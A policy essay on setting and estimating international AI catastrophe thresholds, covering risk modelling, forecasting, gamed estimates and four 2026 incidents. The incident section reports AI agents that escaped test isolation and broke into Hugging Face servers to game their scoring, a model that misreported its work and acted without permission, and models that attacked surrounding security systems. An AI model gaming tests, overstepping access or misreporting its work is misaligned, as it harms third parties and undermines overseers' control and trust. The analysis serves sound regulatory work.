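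Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people, but would also save 5,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research. Its expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, so releasing it would save 4,000 lives a year on average. Someone who cares only about the total would approve the release, but someone who thinks everybody has a right to a minimum level of protection would object that the people it might kill are mostly not the patients it would save. HSE gives weight to both views. Above its upper limit on risk, a benefit can justify the risk only in exceptional circumstances, and below it, regulators compare costs and benefits.

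This arrangement makes sense for a treaty, as long as the states consider benefits when they set the upper limit and not when they apply it. Otherwise every developer will argue that its own model is unusually beneficial.

It is harder to decide whether to be especially averse to large disasters. The argument against is that this aversion can lead to more deaths. If the same money could either halve the risk from system A or cut the risk from system B by a tenth, the first option would save half a life a year on average and the second a tenth of one. A regulator using the steeper slope might still choose the second. The withdrawn HSE guidance reports that research had questioned giving explicit extra weight to large accidents, and it favoured using expected deaths.

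A country that loses 1,000 people still has working hospitals and a government, while one that loses a tenth of its population may not. Counting indirect deaths would account for part of this difference. If a pandemic would kill a million people directly and another million because hospitals and food supplies failed, the toll is two million. But large disasters can also be irreversible, and Koessler and colleagues think this calls for a bigger margin of safety.

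The nuclear limit for individuals fails badly when applied to human extinction, the extreme case. If an AI system had a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone each year, each person's yearly risk would be 1 in a million, which is where ONR's broadly acceptable range begins. The expected toll would be about 8,000 deaths a year, far fewer than die on the roads. Many people would still consider the system unacceptable, because extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. If another 800 billion people would otherwise have lived, the expected loss is about 800,000 lives a year, though no measurement can settle whether a treaty should count those future lives.

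HSE acknowledges that society may reject some risks because the consequences are "too extreme", however unlikely they are. A probability limit of zero would not work, since nobody can prove that a frontier model has no chance of contributing to extinction. The aviation and nuclear rules offer a better approach. The FAA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and ONR expects operators to "practically eliminate" large releases of radiation, either by making them physically impossible or by showing with high confidence that they are extremely unlikely. An AI treaty could require that no single failure, such as a stolen password or a broken monitoring system, could let a dangerous model escape. An inspector could check much of that without estimating the probability of extinction.

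Whoever makes these choices also needs the legitimate authority to do so. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should make them rather than companies, because most of the harm would fall on outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum calls for a multilateral discussion among stakeholders "from across the AI lifecycle", which could leave out people who neither build nor use AI but might die in a disaster. HSE's limit for 50 deaths had a better origin, because it came from the risks of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which Parliament discussed and ministers judged to be just tolerable after improvements.

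There is no world parliament to do the same for AI. HSE's limits are ten times stricter for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them than for workers in the industry, which suggests that the public's views should carry extra weight. By that reasoning, countries that would share the danger but few of the profits have a strong claim to help set the limit. Agreement would still be difficult. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across existing industries. Governments could therefore propose limits that differ by a factor of 100,000 even if they agreed on every fact about a model.

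## Estimating the probability

Governments that had agreed on a limit would still need an estimate to compare with it. They can't calculate the yearly chance that an AI model will help someone start an epidemic from past cases, because there are none. Estimators therefore break the catastrophe into smaller events, put a number on each, and combine the numbers. The result is a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm.

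### Stages and multiplication

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models of AI-aided cyberattack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state's best hackers. Each model multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. In an invented example, 100 gangs that each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5 per cent of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success cost their victims $20 million a year. If AI raises those figures to 120 gangs, 25 attempts, 8 per cent and $250,000, the annual damage triples to $60 million, even though none of the four quantities has doubled.

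The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each stage. Murray and colleagues took their stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network, moving between its computers and stealing data. They assumed that an attack fails if any necessary tactic fails. If an attack needs five tactics and each has an 80 per cent chance of success, the attack succeeds 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). If each chance is 90 per cent, the attack succeeds 59 per cent of the time.

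Multiplying the stages' probabilities gives the right total only if each is conditional on the attacker having completed the earlier stages. Suppose 100 groups try to make a weapon in four stages. Ten would succeed at every stage, and the other 90 would fail at every stage. An estimator who tested all 100 groups at each stage would find a 10 per cent success rate every time and multiply the four rates to get 1 in 10,000. The true figure is 1 in 10, because every group that passes the first stage also passes the rest.

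### From test scores to probabilities

Someone has to decide what a model's score on a hacking test implies for real attacks. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this for one stage of a criminal gang's attack on a large company, the creation and deployment of malware. They gave cybersecurity experts an estimate from professional forecasters that the gang would succeed 25 per cent of the time without AI. They then showed the experts five of the 40 hacking tasks in Cybench. The easiest of these had taken the fastest human team seven minutes, and the hardest had taken five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the gang's chance of success again, assuming its AI model could solve that task but nothing harder.

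The experts first answered alone, then read and discussed each other's answers, then revised their own. This is a version of the Delphi method, a standard way of collecting expert judgement. They put the gang's chance at 30 to 35 per cent with the models available in early 2025, and at 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve all of Cybench.

The second range is wide largely because the experts had discussed the puzzles in two separate groups. On the second-hardest puzzle, one group settled on 55 to 60 per cent and the other on 33. The first group thought the hard puzzles came close to real malware work, while the second thought real work was much messier and few criminals would know how to use the model well. The sample was also small, since only seven experts finished and the researchers excluded two of them for misreading the question. An inspector who verified a model's Cybench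 score would still not know which group was right.

For the later study of nine scenarios, the researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts worked on only one scenario, ransomware against a small business, which required 50 estimates from each of them. For every estimate they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that a risk model often has tens of quantities, each needing an estimate for five levels of AI ability. To save time, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts for the remaining scenarios.

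A computer then combined the answers by picking one expert at random, drawing a value for each quantity from that expert's ranges, multiplying the values, and repeating the process many times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a spread of possible results instead of a single figure.

The estimated damage rose with AI in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two. The falls may be partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off some rare, expensive attacks. In the one scenario that people also estimated, they expected a much larger increase than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times larger. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which seems right.

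Their results would also need converting before a treaty could use them. The researchers estimate average yearly damage, but an average of $20 million could mean a certain loss of $20 million each year or a 2 per cent chance each year of losing $1 billion. Only the second would concern a body that deals with catastrophes. The researchers also assumed that attackers had full use of the AI model, with no working safeguards, and that defenders did not improve.

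### A Bayesian network for phishing

A simple chain of stages is awkward when several causes affect the same stage, or when new evidence arrives every month. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks instead. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each box, called a node, represents something uncertain that can be in one of several states, and each arrow shows that one node affects another. Each node has a table of the probabilities of its states, given the states of the nodes that point to it.

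Jackson and colleagues start with a threshold stated in words, which a model crosses if it changes attackers' methods so much that defenders fall behind or the threat shifts dramatically. They narrow this to social engineering (tricking people), and then to phishing emails. Their example network gives the probability that an employee opens a malicious email. It has nodes for the attack, such as the AI model's command of language, and for the defence, such as email filtering. The inputs would come from tests of AI models, attempts to bypass their safeguards, the prices of criminal AI services, records of past attacks and studies of employee behaviour.

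The example is only an illustration, and the paper does not calculate a final risk. A smaller network with three nodes shows how the arithmetic works:

| Node | If the message is expert quality | If the message is ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the AI-written message | 60 per cent of messages | 40 per cent of messages |
| Email filter | Lets 30 per cent through | Lets 10 per cent through |
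| Employee | Clicks on 54 per cent of those that arrive | Clicks on 12 per cent of those that arrive |

The click rates come from an experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, which compared automated, personalised AI phishing with traditional phishing. The other numbers are invented. The chance that an employee clicks is 10.2 per cent (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.12). If testers find that a new model always writes at expert quality, the chance rises to 16.2 per cent. If the company then buys a filter that stops 90 per cent of expert messages, it falls to 5.4 per cent.

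The network can also be used to work backwards from an outcome to its likely cause. With the original numbers, if an employee has clicked, there is a 95 per cent chance that the message was expert quality (0.0972 ÷ 0.102). A regulator could use the same calculation to find which input matters most and spend its testing budget on that input.

Bayesian networks can mix opinion with data by treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of past cases. Suppose an expert thinks a filter misses 20 per cent of messages, and that opinion counts as 50 cases. If the filter then misses 30 out of 100 real messages, the combined estimate is 27 per cent ((10 + 30) ÷ 150). If the opinion counted as 1,000 cases, the combined estimate would be 21 per cent, so the test would barely change the expert's figure. Reviewers of a network therefore need to know the weights as well as the estimates.

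Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to turn test results into probabilities, and their phishing data illustrate the difficulty. An industry group counted about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. But ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period, and the counts don't distinguish attacks that AI made possible from other attacks. Jackson and colleagues also warn that industry reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand. For use in a treaty, the network would also have to estimate the chance of reaching the harm floor, which is well beyond the chance that someone clicks a phishing email.

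### Estimates for biological attack

Biology has fewer past attacks to learn from, so estimates depend even more on judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the largest study so far. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 leading generalist forecasters, to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change if AI models reached certain abilities or if governments and companies took certain precautions. According to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if models had several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory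 problem-solving.

The increase of 1.2 percentage points is 120 times a marginal limit of 1 in 10,000. Even if the experts had overestimated it by a factor of ten, it would still be 12 times the limit. Rough estimates can therefore be good enough when the result is far from the limit. But the figure is for AI models in general, so a regulator would still have to work out how much of the increase to attribute to any one model.

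*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a narrower risk, an epidemic that a lone attacker starts. It supposes that AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly risk might then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, which the paper equates to 12,000 extra deaths a year on average. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085). Six experts and five superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) reviewed the work and gave similar medians with wide uncertainty. A laboratory trial could measure how many extra people AI enables to make such a virus, so an inspector could check at least that part of the estimate.

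### How far forecasters disagree and how often they are right

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both groups thought biological risks less likely to cause a catastrophe or extinction than AI or nuclear weapons. But they differed greatly on the danger from AI. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Spread evenly over 78 years, these are yearly risks of about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000. Only the AI experts' estimate would exceed a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year.

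The accuracy of past forecasts gives some idea of how far to trust new ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecasts for 2025 were accurate or fairly close on most benchmarks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench. The Cybench error matters because Murray and colleagues used that benchmark to estimate cyber risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared forecasts with the results of the mid-2025 laboratory trial, in which AI gave novices no clear advantage. Superforecasters were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak, and the estimates moved closer together. They also predicted that the likelihood of an outbreak would only double if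 a repeat of the trial found that AI increased the success rate fivefold. Presumably they saw laboratory skill as just one of several obstacles.

One trial is too little evidence to justify relying on superforecasters alone for a whole risk model, so a regulator would do better to ask both groups. It can also avoid relying on predictions of AI progress by asking conditional questions, such as how high the risk would be if a model could solve a given test. The answer remains useful even if such a model arrives three years earlier than expected. But neither track record covers catastrophes, and someone who predicts test scores well may be poor at judging a 1 in 10,000 risk.

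### Why waiting cannot check a small probability

If the yearly risk from one model is p, the chance of n model-years passing without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n such years, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly risk is below the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

To show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year, an agency would therefore need about 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe. With 100 models in use, that would take 300 years. If the risk were exactly 1 in 10,000, an average of three catastrophes would occur in that time. Four years without a catastrophe among 100 models would show only that the risk is below 0.75 per cent (3 ÷ 400), which is 75 times the limit. This calculation also assumes that the models are alike. A clean record for this year's models would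 be weak evidence about much more capable ones.

A year without a catastrophe also does little to settle a disagreement about the risk. Suppose a developer estimates the yearly risk at 1 in 10,000 and an inspector estimates it at 1 in 100. A year without a catastrophe is 99.99 per cent likely if the developer is right and 99 per cent likely if the inspector is right, so it favours the developer by a factor of only about 1.01. A catastrophe would favour the inspector by a factor of 100, but that evidence would come only after the harm had occurred.

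The separate stages are much easier to check. Thirty attempts without a success would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of passing a stage is below about 10 per cent. If an attack has four such stages, 120 attempts could support an overall estimate of about 1 in 10,000. Testers would have to start each stage with people who could complete the earlier ones, to avoid the error in the example of the 100 groups. They would also need safe substitutes for the most dangerous stages. Being able to check each stage is probably the best argument for breaking a catastrophe into stages, since nobody can check the overall probability directly.

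### Shading the estimate

Developers gain from low estimates because a lower risk means an earlier release or fewer safeguards. They can produce a low estimate in a risk model without telling an obvious lie. For example, an attack with seven stages might have an honest estimate of 1 in 2,500 a year, four times the limit of 1 in 10,000. If the developer lowers the probability of each stage by a fifth, such as from 50 to 40 per cent, the total falls to 1 in 12,000 (0.8⁷ = 0.21), which is within the limit. An inspector would find it hard to object to any one of the seven changes, because independent experts in the malware study differed by more than that on a single stage.

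Leaving out a route to catastrophe is even easier. If there are ten equally likely ways for a model to cause a catastrophe and the developer analyses only three, the estimate will be 70 per cent too low even if every number in it is correct. Inspectors who check only the numbers would miss the omission.

The method of averaging can matter more than any of the estimates. If eight experts put the risk at 1 in 100,000 and a ninth puts it at 1 in 100, the median is 1 in 100,000 but the mean is about 1 in 900. A developer would prefer the median. A government that wanted to stop a foreign rival would prefer the mean, and could raise it substantially by getting one alarmist onto the panel. It could also raise the probability of each of the seven stages by a quarter, which would multiply the overall probability by almost five.

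### What would make estimates more trustworthy

The most obvious remedy is for people other than the developer to make the estimate. An international body could choose the experts, pay them whatever their answer, and fix the questions and the method of averaging before anyone sees the test results. The split between the two malware groups suggests that it should also use several panels that do not confer with each other, because a single panel's estimate could depend on which experts were on it. Independent experts would still rely on the developer for much of their information, so they would need a right of access to the model and its test records.

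Publishing the assumptions behind an estimate would let other people redo the calculation. Murray and colleagues hope that specific numbers will help experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". Knowing that is much more useful to a treaty body than hearing two governments' overall estimates. If one side's estimate is ten times the other's and most of the gap comes from a single stage, the body can order a test of that stage. Full publication would be unwise for biology, because a good risk model would show an attacker which steps are the hardest. The organisers of the 2022 tournament kept one question about pathogens out of the main event for a similar reason. Inspectors could see the full version, and the public could see a summary.

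Estimators should also give ranges instead of single numbers, but the treaty must then specify which part of the range counts. An estimate of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 could pass or fail a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the upper end must be below the limit, the developer has a reason to do research that narrows the range, but also a reason to find overconfident experts. In the cyber study, some experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as they should, but others hardly did. The body could keep a record of each expert's forecasts on questions that will be answered soon, such as the result of the next laboratory trial, and give less weight to experts whose ranges are often wrong.

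Insurers seem well suited to estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would be a good way to estimate the cost of a disaster, but if the government supplies the scenario, someone else must still estimate its probability.

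The legal scholar Gabriel Weil goes further and argues for compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers put their own capital behind their assessments. An insurer that covered a developer for $1 billion against a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk would charge at least $1 million a year, and that price would be a public estimate of the risk. Such prices would be useful evidence about billion-dollar cyberattacks, but weak evidence about the largest disasters, such as pandemics. An insurer that priced a 1 in 1,000 risk as 1 in 10,000 could profit from the mistake for decades before losing anything. Like the developer, it would also have little reason to care about damage beyond what it could pay.

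### The nuclear precedent

The usual reply to these doubts is that nuclear regulators also began without data. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces modern risk modelling to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts used fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and event trees, which work forwards from a first failure to its possible results. They estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, long before anyone could have checked that figure by counting meltdowns.

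The study's later history supports both sides, since its list of weak points was more valuable than its overall estimate. Reviewers concluded in 1978 that it had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a small loss of coolant and operator errors, both of which the study had identified as important dangers. Counting Three Mile Island, the cores of five large power reactors have since melted in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is crude because the study covered only two American designs, but its estimate seems to have been several times too low.

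People estimating AI risk have less to work with than nuclear engineers, who had failure records for pumps and valves and could list most of the ways a reactor might fail. Jackson and colleagues think the engineers' methods fit frontier AI poorly without major changes, because people use the same model for countless purposes and its failures are harder to list in advance. Reactors also run for decades, so operators have time to learn from small faults, while developers replace a frontier model within months.

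The precedent is still a good reason to start making estimates now. The EU's Code of Practice already asks developers for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues note that it does not define the term and that experts have not agreed on a definition. A treaty could specify a method and require a risk model for every frontier model. Nuclear regulators required strong containment buildings before they had reliable probabilities, and an AI regulator could likewise require safeguards at the weak points that a risk model reveals, even while experts still disagree about the overall probability.

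## The three definitions applied to four events of 2026

Four events from the second half of 2026 show how the definitions work on real cases, where the facts are incomplete and the people who know most have a stake in the answer. A simple version of each definition is enough for this purpose:

- Outcome-based: an AI model has materially contributed to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.
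- Capability-based: a model can carry out a serious attack on a defended organisation largely unaided.
- Probability-based: the chance of $1 billion in damage within a year is above 1 per cent.

These tests are illustrations, and no treaty should adopt them as they stand. The capability-based test was also written with hindsight. A drafter in 2025 might well have written it about pathogens, and it would then have covered none of the four events.

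### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the set included 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved. OpenAI meant most of its agents to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages anyway, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. They attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could pass off cheating as honest work. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scoring did not include the check they were trying to get around.

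The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) adds that the agents reached five customer datasets, but that Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to any software it had shipped. Nobody has reported an injury or a loss anywhere near $1 billion, so the incident does not meet the outcome-based definition.

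The cost of the response should not count toward the floor, because a developer could then stay under the floor by taking fewer precautions. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. If a company spent $30 billion a year on computing and all of it stood idle for that long, the cost would be about $1.2 billion (30 × 14 ÷ 365), but OpenAI's pause was narrower.

The damage was small partly because of the agents' goals. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A criminal with the same access might have demanded a ransom or tampered with models that other companies download. The outcome-based test could then give a different result, although the agents' ability and the security failure would be the same.

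The agents met the capability-based test on a fairly clear date, 11 July, when they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers with no human directing them. But they demonstrated the ability on a real company. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and the internet without permission. OpenAI also found that its existing monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, had it been running on these tests. A capability trigger therefore needs rules for the testing itself, since a test of a dangerous ability can be the first time anyone is exposed to it.

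People could still reasonably score this differently. OpenAI did not rate July's models as Critical for cyber capability, but that threshold requires attacks on "many" well-defended systems, while the test here requires an attack on only one organisation. A sceptic could also say that 700 agents are not "a model". Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run, so an inspector who tested one copy might have cleared the model. The wording should therefore cover a model running in as many copies as its developer uses.

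The probability-based test depends on a number that nobody knows. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Suppose such break-ins happen three times a year across the industry, and one in 200 would do $1 billion in damage. The yearly chance of that much damage is then 1.5 per cent, which is above the test's limit. If only one in 500 would do that much damage, the chance is 0.6 per cent, which is below the limit. The result is also below the limit if the test applies to each developer separately, because a developer with one break-in a year, at one in 200, has a 0.5 per cent chance.

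The estimate would also depend on which uses of the model it covered. OpenAI found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software. If the whole risk also fell a hundredfold, 1.5 per cent would become 0.015 per cent. An estimate that covered only released products would therefore have looked reassuring in July but would have been irrelevant to what happened.

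Outsiders could check more than usual in this case. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' work. But OpenAI limited the scope mostly to the week of 7 to 13 July and could remove non-public information from the report. Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary with the same title that the extent of the security compromise was also outside the scope. The independent evidence is therefore good on what the agents could do but thin on how much harm they did. An inspector assessing the harm would do better to start with Hugging Face, which recovered its own record of about 17,600 agent actions.

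### The Binance theft

In late October, hackers took $6.34 billion in assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) traces the theft to a campaign that began in June and involved fake job interviews, malicious downloads and the takeover of several employees' devices. The FBI blamed North Korea (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*), which denied it.

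Binance and other platforms froze about $2.85 billion of the $6.34 billion stolen, which leaves $3.49 billion. At least that much should count towards a harm floor, even if customers are compensated, because compensation only moves the loss to whoever pays for it. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), Binance had replenished 98 per cent of the affected token assets by 31 October. If that share applied to the full sum and were subtracted, the loss would be about $127 million, well under the floor, so a treaty should say that compensation does not reduce the count.

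It is much harder to say whether an AI model materially contributed. Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among five techniques, and EconoTimes reports that the company's internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets. If that step was essential, AI contributed to a loss several times the floor. The opposing argument is that the attackers would probably have found another way. Greig points out that the tactics resemble dozens of North Korean attacks over the previous five years, and Binance had stopped 57 other attempts by North Korean hackers in 2026.

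The tool also belonged to the victim. If burglars steal a caretaker's keys, the keys contribute to the burglary, but few people would blame the locksmith. An investigator could ask whether the AI tool did anything that ordinary software with the same permissions would not have done. If it only gave the attackers access, the failure was in how Binance set its permissions. If it mistook a malicious instruction for a legitimate one, or found a route that the attackers had not, the model's own behaviour mattered. Binance has the best evidence on this, but concern about customers and regulators may influence what it discloses.

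The theft is the only one of the four events that passes the harm floor, and AI mattered least in it. Even if the theft met an agency's outcome trigger, the agency could do little in response. Suspending the model behind the tool would not return the money or hinder the thieves, and it would cut off many other businesses that had done nothing wrong.

The theft does not meet the capability-based definition. People planned and ran this campaign for months, so it is not evidence that a model could do the same largely unaided.

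The probability-based test has a different problem. Taken literally, its limit of 1 per cent a year was already far exceeded, even before considering AI's role. The previous record was a $1.4 billion loss at another exchange, Bybit, according to AiSeek's *Binance says about $6.3 billion was stolen in the largest crypto hack* (2026). That was in 2025, so thieves have taken more than $1 billion from an exchange in two consecutive years.

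A drafter could limit the test to the risk that one model adds, but a one-point increase is tiny for a danger this common. Suppose a billion-dollar theft happens in half of all years. A model that raised the annual chance from 50 to 51 per cent would reach the threshold, but thefts would be too infrequent for anyone to detect the change. The threshold works much better for disasters that have never happened, where even one percentage point is a large increase.

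### Weaknesses in widely used cryptography

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The companies reported the flaws to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They are withholding their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of discovery.

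Nobody has reported an attack, so the outcome-based test is not met, but the news did move prices. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Bitcoin rose by about $1,400 around the time of the statement and had lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). With about 20 million coins in existence, that drop took roughly $28 billion off their total value. SB 53 excludes falls in the value of shares, but that exclusion does not cover bitcoin. A harm floor should exclude changes in the market price of any asset, because otherwise a price fall caused by a press release could meet it.

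Taken literally, the capability-based test is not met either. Finding a mathematical flaw is not an attack on an organisation, and turning the flaw into an attack may take years of further work. It is also unclear from the statement how much the human researchers contributed, so we cannot tell whether the work was "largely unaided". Yet this ability could prove more dangerous than the one OpenAI's agents showed in July when they broke into Hugging Face, because a practical break in a common algorithm would expose everyone who relies on it rather than one company. A better threshold would also cover a model that can find serious flaws in a protection many organisations share.

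Suspending the models would not be enough here, because some people at both companies now know about the flaws. The agency would also need rules about who may keep the findings and how securely they must store them. Few capability thresholds cover this, since they are based on the assumption that the danger stays in the model.

The main difficulty is verification. An inspector from a third country could not check the finding unless the companies or the US government chose to share it. If the weakness allowed a practical attack, the inspector could encrypt a new message and ask the company to decrypt it, which would prove the ability without revealing the method. This test would not work if the weakness made an attack much easier but still impractical, and the public statement does not rule out either case.

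Estimating the probability requires the same secret details, plus a guess about how other people will act. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone hostile finds a flaw within a year, a 30 per cent chance that they can then use it before their targets switch to new encryption, and a 50 per cent chance that the damage reaches $1 billion. The yearly risk is then 1.5 per cent, which meets the test. If the chance of finding the flaw is 5 per cent instead, the risk is 0.75 per cent, which does not meet it.

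The US government's warnings show why even rough numbers would help. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. They may be compatible, for example if the danger is small this winter but large over ten years, or if it is serious only for a few very sensitive networks. If officials had given a likelihood, a period and a size of harm, readers could have told whether the two statements conflicted.

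The discovery also arguably lowered the risk. The flaws had always existed, and another laboratory might have found them later and kept quiet. Both companies now plan to finish replacing their own vulnerable encryption in the first half of 2027, years earlier than previously planned, and others may follow. But rivals now know that there are flaws to find. A test that measured only the added risk could therefore give a positive or a negative result, depending on how soon the estimator thought someone else would have made the same discovery.

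### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

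No one has reported any harm from the model, so it does not meet the outcome-based test. It almost certainly meets the capability-based test, since Zeff reports that it was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But its capability does not explain why OpenAI shelved it. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had already met the Critical threshold for cyber capability, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced its release on 3 September with stronger safeguards. OpenAI shelved the newer model within a month of that release because of how it behaved.

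None of the three definitions mentions this kind of problem, although a probability estimate can include it. Suppose people give a model a billion tasks a year and it oversteps its permission in one out of 200,000. If monitoring stops 99.9 per cent of those cases, five get through. If one in 1,000 of these would do $1 billion in damage, the yearly risk is 0.5 per cent. A successor that oversteps four times as often, with the same monitoring, would have a risk of 2 per cent. If the limit lies between those two figures, only the first model passes, though their abilities may be identical. These numbers are invented, and the one-in-1,000 chance of such damage would be very hard to measure.

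Testers can measure the tendency itself more easily. After the July break-in, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they targeted the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, did so in 56 per cent of tests, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. An international body could set a limit on this kind of rate. But by the rule of three, a model that did so in none of 100 tests could still have a true rate of about 3 per cent.

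The habit behind this event can waste someone's afternoon or lead a model to break into a company, depending on what the model can do and what it has access to. Most of GPT-6.1 Astra's false claims to have done work probably just waste an afternoon, and some people would say that makes it a bad product, not a subject for a discussion of catastrophe. But some of July's agents showed the same habit when they recognised that attacking Hugging Face might be outside their task and carried on.

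The company held its model back voluntarily, on the basis of its own tests, which weakens the case others would make that the decision proves the system works. A shelved model also still exists. OpenAI never meant to release the internal research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. If a treaty applied only to releases, a developer could comply by cancelling the launch and keep using the model internally.

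### When each test would have switched on

An international body can act only on what it knows, so the date a test was met matters less than the date outsiders could tell that it had been. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, ten days after the test was met. The size of the Binance loss was public within days of the theft, but the company did not publish its account of the AI tool until 3 November. The gap for the cryptographic weaknesses is unknown because the companies are withholding the dates.

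| Event | Outcome-based: harm above the floor | Capability-based: serious attack largely unaided | Probability-based: yearly risk above 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Off | On from 11 July; outsiders could tell from 21 July | Disputed; depends on how many such break-ins would become disasters |
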